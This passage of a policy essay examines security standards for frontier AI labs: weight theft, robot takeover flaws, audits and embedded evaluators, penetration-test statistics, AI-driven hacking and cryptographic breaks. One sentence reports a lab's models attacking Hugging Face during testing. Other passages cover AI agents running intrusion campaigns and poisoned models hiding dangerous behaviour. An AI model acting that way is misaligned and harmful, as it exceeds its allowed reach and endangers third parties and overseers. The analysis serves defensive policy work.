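A lab could reasonably accept this risk for a small model whose theft would do little harm. But a standard that required SL3 for every model a frontier lab makes would probably prevent the lab from selling on-device models. So the required level has to depend on what each model can do.

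Robots are also harder to update. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* notes that machines often stay in use for 20 years or more. Anthropic, by contrast, retired Claude Opus 3 less than two years after releasing it. Somebody has to decide who fixes a robot's model after the lab stops supporting it. The owner may also postpone an update because installing it stops production, or never connect the robot to the network that delivers updates.

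In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1, the robot in the Artificial Analysis simulation. The robots relied on built-in encryption keys that had already become public. An infected robot could infect others nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering them in July. After the researchers published the flaw, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

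Less than a year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a different way to take over the G1, and this time Unitree cooperated. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company fixed the part of the problem on its cloud servers within about two months, but that fixing the flaws inside the robots would take longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme had tried the attack on only two robots, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a full warehouse.

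An attacker with this access could switch off the G1's collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and could injure a child by walking into them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help, because someone who controls the robot's computer doesn't have to ask the model for anything. This applies even to Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 99.5% of the disguised harmful instructions in Google's new test for robots, up from 82% for an earlier Google model.

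### The rules for machines

Europe's Machinery Regulation applies to machines that go on sale from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect their machines against "corruption", which includes deliberate tampering that creates a hazard. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that a machine must also keep evidence of changes to its safety software, even authorised ones.

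A European standard, EN 50742, which was in its final vote in October, is supposed to turn this into specific measures. IBF Solutions describes a procedure in which the maker lists the parts that affect safety, estimates how likely an attack on them is, and chooses one of four levels, SRSL0 to SRSL3. The machine should start only software with the maker's digital signature, and go into a safe state if it detects tampering. Makers can instead follow IEC 62443, an established family of standards for industrial control systems. EN 50742 doesn't cover machines installed before its publication, so it excludes most robots now in use.

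The similar names of RAND's SL3 and SRSL3 could mislead a drafter. RAND's SL3 is about preventing the theft of weights, while SRSL3 is for safety functions that face a significant or critical attack potential. A robot could meet SRSL3 even if its owner could copy the weights.

Industrial robots also have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 revision added cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader and covers most products with software. Its duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents began in September 2026. The remaining obligations apply from December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*.

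### One leaked signing key in three places

A signing key is a secret number that a company uses to make digital signatures. Anyone who steals it can sign malware that the company's machines will accept. Suppose a lab also sells face-recognition gates and warehouse robots in Europe, has used one key to sign all its software, and finds that key on a public website.

| System | What to do first | What could make things worse | Main rules for the first days |
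|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Stop accepting the key and block outgoing data | Letting the run continue during the investigation | The lab's own security policy; the European code for a serious breach |
| Face-recognition gate | Put a guard at the entrance and cut the gate off from stored templates | Locking the doors with people inside | Fire rules; the Cyber Resilience Act; data-protection law if someone reached the templates |
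| Warehouse robot | Move people away and bring the robot to a safe stop | Cutting power or the network connection without checking the effect | Workplace safety law; the Cyber Resilience Act; the Machinery Regulation for newer robots |

The lab owns or rents every machine in the cluster, so it can replace the key the same day. It loses some training time and may have to return to a checkpoint from before the leak.

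At the gate, the customer that employs the staff has to find out whether anyone copied the staff's face templates. If someone did, and the theft puts people at risk, EU data-protection law normally gives the customer 72 hours to notify the authorities. The AI Act may add little, because its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

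The robot is the hardest case. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely, but a humanoid may fall on someone if it loses power, and disconnecting a robot may disable the button that stops it remotely. The safe-state rule in EN 50742 doesn't help much, since malware signed with the real key passes the robot's signature check. The required log is more useful, because the maker can compare the updates installed on a robot with the updates the maker released.

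The maker also has to replace the stolen key before the thief can block the replacement. The new key has to arrive in an update, which the robots may check against the old key that the thief also has. Makris warned that malware could stop a Unitree robot from accepting new firmware, so a thief who acts first might lock the maker out. A second key, stored separately for emergencies, would avoid this, but the maker has to build it in before selling the robot.

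Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, and a leak that lets others install malware should qualify. The lab would therefore have one day to report the stolen key's effect on its products, but up to five days under the European code to report a serious breach of the cluster involving the same key.

### One broad standard or several narrow ones

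Supporters of a broad standard for all AI products can point to risks that pass from one stage to the next. If someone poisons a model's training data, the lab may unknowingly sign and ship the poisoned model, and the robot maker has no way to inspect the data. The model would still pass the signature checks in EN 50742. With separate standards, each company could meet its own requirements while nobody tested the model for a hidden behaviour that makes the robot dangerous.

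Supporters of narrow standards answer that a text for everyone has to be vague. A rule to "fail safely" would mean closing connections in a cluster but opening doors at a gate, so specialists would still need to write the details. Company size matters too, because a handful of frontier labs can afford defences against crime syndicates, while a small robot maker might go out of business if it had to guard its office the same way.

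The European Union accepted parts of both arguments when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. It defended common requirements for high-risk AI on the grounds that AI brings its own risks, such as unpredictable behaviour and new kinds of attack. But it also moved machinery out of most of the act, because the act might overlap with the machinery rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Rules for high-risk biometric systems stay in the AI Act and apply from 2 December 2027.

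KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, notes that the machinery change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the change's effect will depend on requirements the Commission has yet to write. If those requirements are weak, the change will have reduced the protections that apply to robots.

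The Cyber Resilience Act offers a compromise. Its first standard, published on 18 November, sets general principles for many kinds of product. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that more specific standards will build on it, with over 30 in preparation altogether. This takes longer than writing one document, but experts on door locks and experts on web browsers don't have to agree on every detail.

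For frontier AI, a narrow standard for development seems better, provided it includes rules for handing a model to a product maker. The standard could require the lab to use a different signing key for each product, share the results of its tests for hidden behaviours, warn product makers within a day if an intruder may have altered the model, and state how long it will supply fixes. These duties would cover much of what the separate standards would otherwise miss. They would work less well for open-weight models, because a lab that publishes its weights doesn't know who has put them in a robot and could only post a public warning.

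## Checking whether a lab meets the standard

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former member of the White House National Security Council who has examined both labs' defences, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and should be required to.

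Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. RAND does not appear to have published the assessments, so it is unclear what evidence it used.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. An outside reviewer can read policies, interview former employees and look for leaked passwords, but can't find out whether an alarm goes off when someone copies a checkpoint. That doesn't mean the rating is too low, though, because the reviewer will miss weaknesses as well as strengths.

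The rating is also consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, whose security aims fall slightly short of SL3 because they don't cover defending against sophisticated insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier newsletter essay, also put frontier labs at roughly SL3. It mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI's defences today. OpenAI has published no comparable aim to check its rating against.

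### Five ways to check a lab

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Weaknesses that staff already know about | Weaknesses that staff overlook or have reason to play down | None for outsiders |
| Document audit | Whether the lab's rules meet the standard and its records match its rules | Systems and events that nobody recorded | Policies, logs, internal reviews, answers from staff |
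| Certification | That an approved auditor found the requirements met, within a stated scope | Anything outside the scope, and later changes | The same, plus visits and spot checks |
| Penetration testing | That a particular way in works | Routes the testers didn't try or couldn't afford | Permission to attack, and preferably a login |
| Embedded outsiders | How the lab behaves between audits | Whatever they lack the skill, time or permission to examine | Accounts, offices and conversations like an employee's |

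Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did in its August report, but a company that assesses itself also decides how to interpret doubtful evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of that report about models that automate AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab could also interpret doubtful evidence about theft in its own favor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, but a good grade for a written policy doesn't prove that the controls work.

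A document audit lets an outsider question the company's account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor concerned about theft could ask for the log of every copy of the weights and compare it with the approvals. This would expose a lab that ignored its own two-person rule, but not the unregistered pieces of a checkpoint on the training machines, because they appear in neither the log nor the approvals.

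Certification adds a fixed list of requirements and an auditor approved by a recognised body. Customers and insurers can then rely on the result without studying the evidence. But nobody can certify a lab at SL3 today, because RAND didn't write its lists of controls as a compliance scheme. A lab can get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but it usually lasts three years, with shorter checks in between, and a lab can change a great deal in that time.

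### How closely anyone looked

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed a more demanding kind of audit that explicitly covers the theft of models and user data. Auditors would verify a lab's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would interview staff and see non-public records of training, computing and management decisions.

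The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At that level, auditors get more access, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

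Assurance levels would help with disputes like the one in December. They describe how closely somebody checked a lab's security level, such as SL3, which describes how well the lab defends itself. An SL3 rating from reviewers who never entered the building is a different finding from one reached after months of inspection, but the press reported only the security level. A standard could forbid publishing a security level without its assurance level.

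Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. They note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each audit should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. For example, a lab's approval might lapse when the lab moves weights to a new data centre or suspends two-person approval. Software could monitor the settings that change quickly, while auditors return to check things that change more slowly, such as management.

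The harder problem is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and can look for a lenient one. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms, and wait before moving between a lab and an auditing job. It would also create a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Nearly 50 people contributed to the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess labs and so may benefit if audits become normal. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, though it doesn't weaken the case for outside checks.

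### What thirty failed break-ins prove

Penetration testing is the most direct check, because someone tries to steal something. In September 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported one such effort, part of a bug-hunting programme in which an attacker used one company's model against another's product. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but it is much harder to learn anything from a failed attempt.

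Suppose a lab hires people to steal a dummy checkpoint, and all 30 of their independent attempts fail. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. A lab that would lose its weights to 5% of attempts therefore has about a 21% chance of stopping all 30.

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only those values of *p* that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 9.5%, so the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. The next table extends the calculation. Its last column uses RAND's upper limit of $1 million for one SL3 operation.

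| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance at that rate that at least one of ten later attacks succeeds | Cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | $30 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | $100 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | $300 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | $3 billion |

A lab could afford the cost in the first row of the table, and perhaps the second. But a realistic imitation of an SL4 attack could cost up to $10 million, and at that price every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

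Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the attempts are independent. Thirty attempts by one team with one set of tools may all fail for the same reason, such as not knowing how to attack the management controllers in the servers. In the extreme case they count as a single attempt, and one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. AI agents could make thousands of attempts cheaply, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same weaknesses. A lab would probably learn more from five teams with different backgrounds than from one team that makes five times as many attempts.

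The calculation also applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose a lab has four independent layers of defence, as RAND asks at SL4, and hired testers have a 20% chance of getting through each. They would get through all four about once in 625 attempts, so there is about a 95% chance that 30 attempts in a row would fail. A state with a 70% chance at each layer would succeed about one time in four, and more tests by the same people wouldn't reveal that. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an advantage at each layer can multiply into a much larger one overall.

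A lab can partly correct for this by starting its testers behind the first layer, with a valid login or a planted flaw that stands in for a zero-day, and seeing whether the next layer stops them. Testing one layer at a time also needs fewer attempts, because each layer fails more often than the whole system. But the lab still has to guess what a state attacker can do.

Only governments know much about what foreign state hackers can do. Rosen wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Government testers could come closer than a private firm to matching those hackers' skill, but they would probably keep their best zero-days out of the test.

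### Outsiders who work inside the lab

Both companies recently agreed to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

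OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

None of these agreements seems to be mainly about theft. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a related agreement in September, lists tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards, but not protection of the weights. METR's published work on the labs has mostly concerned what models might do, including a pilot study early this year of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its new access also covers Anthropic's practices and incidents, so it might come across a theft or a missing control. But judging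 a model's behaviour takes different expertise from finding a tampered server, so a lab could have several embedded assessors and still have none qualified to say whether it meets SL3.

An embedded security assessor could see things that the other methods miss. Someone working in LiteLLM's office, for example, might have heard the same day that the company had relaxed its rule for approving releases. The assessor could also watch how staff respond to an alarm or count how often managers grant exceptions.

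But these assessors are insiders too. A spy who recruited an assessor or stole their laptop might gain much of an employee's access. The standard would have to apply the same vetting and access limits to assessors as to staff. An assessor checking security against theft would need to see who can read the weights, not the weights themselves.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the labs, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

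The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published METR's terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the essay's objection, but its point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Under a voluntary scheme, a lab that ended an agreement after a critical report would perhaps suffer only embarrassment. Accenture's independence is also open to question, because it makes money by helping businesses use AI and plans to invest at least $1 billion alongside Anthropic in evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

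### What a lab can safely publish

An assessor who finds that nobody monitors a lab's management network can't publish the finding without showing attackers where to start. If the assessor writes only that the lab's security is "adequate", readers have to take it on trust. The December reviews had both drawbacks. The public learned that the labs were weak, but got no evidence for judging that claim or Anthropic's reply.

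The problem has already arisen with assessments on other subjects. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't already public, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

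For security against theft, the case for redaction is stronger, but it doesn't cover everything. Good encryption stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys remain secret, and much the same is true of a rule that two people must approve each copy. A state that wants a lab's weights will assume that such rules exist. The dangerous details are the exceptions and mistakes, such as which machines lack an update, what size of transfer sets off an alarm, and which employees can approve a copy. A public summary can leave all of these out and still be specific:

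> Between March and May, three outside teams made 30 attempts to remove a dummy checkpoint, starting with a research engineer's normal access. Two attempts succeeded. The lab closed both routes by August, and the teams could not use them again. The tests covered every site that holds unreleased weights, but did not simulate a state attacker with zero-days. The lab paid for the tests and removed details from this summary, but none that would change the conclusion.

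An attacker learns very little from this summary. A customer or legislator learns who was trying to get in and how often they succeeded, and can see that the result isn't evidence about attacks by states. The summary should also give the date the findings expire and describe any disagreement between the lab and the testers.

Whether a flaw can be made public also depends on whether it has been fixed. The lab in the example could mention the two successes because it had already closed the routes. If a flaw is in a chip and the repair takes years, the assessor may have to leave it out of the public summary and report it to somebody who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the lab's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Those regulators need good security too, since a thief who stole a collection of unredacted audits would learn the weak points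 of every frontier lab at once.

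## Keeping the standard current as threats change

A lab's approval can go out of date even if the lab changes nothing, because attackers improve. The standard can go out of date too, because its requirements reflect the attacks its drafters knew about, and a consensus standard usually takes years to write.

### How long drafting takes

A new ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO then reviews it at least every five years, though a review doesn't always produce a new edition. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 wasn't replaced until 2022.

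Europe's AI standards have taken longer than planned. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, by April 2025. Their joint AI committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies gave the most delayed drafts to a small group and let drafts that passed their first public vote skip the final one, hoping to publish by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk AI, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The standards cover uses of AI such as hiring, so even if they had been on time, they would have done little to protect a frontier lab's weights.

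NIST is trying to shorten the process by writing a thorough draft itself and handing it to a standards body as a starting point. It began this "Zero Drafts" project in March 2025 and released the first public draft, on what developers should publish about their models and datasets, in July 2026. A second draft, on testing, is still an outline, and neither draft is about security. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that NIST will seek more rounds of comment before submitting the text. NIST expects the standards body to change it again after that. NIST wants to work faster and hear from more kinds of people, and admits that doing both is hard.

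Some texts have appeared sooner, but none of them needed the approval of a consensus body.

| Text | Start | Stage reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ISO standard | First proposal | Published | About 3 years |
| NIST's first Zero Draft | March 2025 | First public draft, July 2026 | 16 months |
| Draft SL5 standard | March 2025 | Version 0.1, March 2026 | 12 months |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | 10 months |
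| Release 5.2.0 of NIST's control catalogue | June 2025 | Published, August 2025 | Under 3 months |

The update in the last row is encouraging, but it covered only how to install software fixes safely. An executive order had set the deadline, and NIST had twenty years of existing text to build on.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

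If the length of tasks that models can manage kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase. Models would go from managing 27-hour tasks when the drafters first meet to managing tasks of about 14 working years when they publish the standard.

Small errors in the doubling time change that factor a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a doubling time 10% longer would reduce the three-year factor to roughly 550, and one 10% shorter would raise it to roughly 2,200. The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

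None of this measures the ability to attack a lab. METR's tasks are largely software work, and nobody is trying to catch the model while it does them. A task that takes a thousand times longer is also not a thousand times harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for a model, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as those that take thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

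Models also do worse on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

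However, this objection is weaker for hacking than for most work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and labs can therefore train a model by rewarding success. Hacking is similar because an attack tool either works or doesn't, as Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). So METR's curve could exaggerate AI progress in general and still be a fair warning about break-ins, though tests of actual attacks are better evidence.

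### A test that lasted one use

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small company with weak defences. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the test network in every completed run the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That cost and time are both below the $1,000 and several days that RAND allows its weakest attacker, an amateur.

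A frontier lab should be harder to break into than Zero Energy, which had no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using these models for hacking. The NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

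The safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects comparable hacking ability during 2027 in open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards. The four-to-six-month lag is much shorter than any ordinary drafting schedule, and it is more useful to a drafter than METR's doubling time because it is roughly how long labs have to prepare once a leading model shows a new skill.

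The NCSC also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. RAND's feasibility scores for the 38 attack vectors date from 2024.

### When skill stops being scarce

RAND categorizes attackers by an operation's resources, which works best when skill takes a lot of resources to obtain. AI lets attackers obtain some of that skill with few resources. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Less capable models are useful too. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a group, including two Chinese undergraduates, that ran Claude around the clock and got more than a dozen potential zero-days in one month.

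That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Reuters notes that people in these campaigns often supervised the operations instead of carrying them out themselves.

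These cases affect how a drafter should word an exclusion. If students can find a dozen zero-days, a standard that excuses a lab whenever the thief used two or more zero-days would excuse thefts by students. Similarly, a rule that gives staff until the next morning to investigate an alarm becomes too lenient if an intruder needs only three hours.

Drafters can't simply rank attackers by skill. Anthropic found that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) had already questioned whether an attacker's skill or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose.

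There are good reasons to be sceptical. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse. The zero-days are only "potential" ones, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind the report. More importantly, Martin notes that software makers issued record numbers of fixes over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) takes a middle position. It expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but probably not to change their goals.

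The expected rise in attacks has not appeared, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about espionage, because spies try not to be noticed. If a drafting committee waited for the attack statistics to rise, it would start its three years of work after the damage had begun.

The list of threats should now include a lab's own models. In July 2026, during testing, a lab's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A standard written only to keep people out would need new rules on what a model under test can reach.

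### If encryption fails

A standard that requires encrypted checkpoints, encrypted links and signed software depends on the mathematics behind them being sound, and AI has begun to test whether it is.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old method for encryption and signatures.

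A careful lab has little to fix after either result, because nobody had deployed HAWK and US government rules have barred federal agencies from making new signatures with 1024-bit RSA since 2014. The unpublished findings are harder to act on. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement* on recent advances in cryptography, after telling the US government about weaknesses they had found. The companies consider these weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and have restricted access to the details. Restricting access is probably responsible, but people drafting a standard can't tell from the statement which methods to stop requiring.

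A standard can still prepare labs in case a cryptographic method becomes unsafe. It could require a lab to list where it uses each method and to show in drills that it can replace one within a set number of days. Replacing a method is easy in most software but hard in chips that can check only one kind of signature.

Backup defenses also have to fail for different reasons. The paired encryption devices in the draft SL5 standard come from different manufacturers, but both would fail if they used the same encryption method and someone broke it. A hardware limit on outgoing data would still slow a thief down, because it doesn't rely on encryption.

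Replacing a broken encryption method can't protect data that a spy has already copied. A state that recorded a lab's encrypted traffic this year could decrypt it later. This may be tolerable for model weights, since an old model loses much of its value, but an unpublished training method or a customer's medical questions could remain sensitive for much longer.

### What defenders gain

Attackers can use a flaw that AI finds only until someone fixes it, and AI helps with fixing too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. He adds that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. The British government planned a four-week trial of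 AI on its own networks, then extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

The NCSC believes defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Frontier labs have a further advantage because they can test their defences with a new model before anyone else has it.

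But a flaw can stay open after it is found. According to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists. Part of the difficulty, as Chismon argues, is that an attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a failed defence can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive step. Chismon thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

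The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours. Applying that deadline to all of a lab's systems would conflict with long training runs and with waiting periods for new packages. A standard written before 2026 might reasonably have set one deadline for all fixes. It now makes more sense to set a very short deadline for internet-facing systems and to allow isolation as a temporary substitute for fixes elsewhere.

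### Four ways to update the text

Outcome-based rules need the fewest changes. A rule that labs must stop anyone from removing checkpoints unnoticed still applies when the thief uses AI, though labs have to find better ways to comply. Somebody still has to update the tests for compliance. A lab that stops human testers for two weeks hasn't shown that it could stop hundreds of AI agents, and Zero Energy shows how quickly a carefully built test can become too easy.

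Outcomes that define the attacker by budget become stricter whenever attacks get cheaper, even if nobody amends the standard. RAND allows $10,000 for one SL2 operation, which would pay for about 60 successful runs at Zero Energy's median price. This keeps the protection up to date, but neither a lab nor its auditor can know exactly when the lab stopped complying.

Scheduled revision is more predictable, so labs can budget for it and auditors can learn the new text in advance. But complying with a new edition can take as long as drafting it. The payment card industry published version 4.0 of its rules in March 2022 but didn't make some of the new requirements mandatory until March 2025. Even if a standard changed every year, time horizons would grow about tenfold between editions at METR's rate. Frequent revision also works poorly for some requirements, because a lab that orders chips to meet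 one edition may receive them after the next two have come out.

Another option is to tie stronger requirements to what models can do. Lab policies already do this for dangerous abilities in the lab's own models. A standard could also take into account the models attackers can use, and require labs to respond faster to alarms once any model completes a certain AISI test. The requirement would then take effect without a new round of drafting.

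Choosing the test is difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always solved it, although both came out in the second half of 2026, so a trigger set at Zero Energy would have given no early warning. A trigger set at The Last Ones would have given several months' warning, but it might have imposed burdens on labs because a model had broken into a weakly defended network. A lab could also keep its best model private or dispute the result. And a trigger is useless if nobody has written the stronger requirements in advance, as OpenAI found in August when it had to draw up new security rules while work on Astra was paused.

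For a sudden discovery, such as a broken encryption method, only an emergency amendment is fast enough. Governments can already issue emergency orders to their own agencies. In December 2020 CISA gave US civilian agencies until noon the next day to disconnect a compromised SolarWinds network-management product. No standards body can give frontier labs an order like that. If one could, it would have little time to consult the people who run the labs' systems, and a bad instruction would affect every lab at once. It might also have to keep its reasons secret, as with the recent cryptographic findings, and labs would then have to obey without knowing whether the change made sense.

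A drafter could limit these failures by setting different revision rules for different parts of the standard. The main text would state outcomes and change every few years. A small technical group would revise an annex of tests, deadlines and approved cryptographic methods every six months, or sooner if a model passed an agreed test. Emergency changes would lapse after 90 days unless the wider membership confirmed them.

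Buildings and chips take longer to change than a deadline, so the standard's drafters have to guess what attackers will be able to do several years ahead. Overestimating attackers wastes money, while underestimating them may leave the lab with weak hardware for years.

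## Getting competing labs and governments to accept one standard

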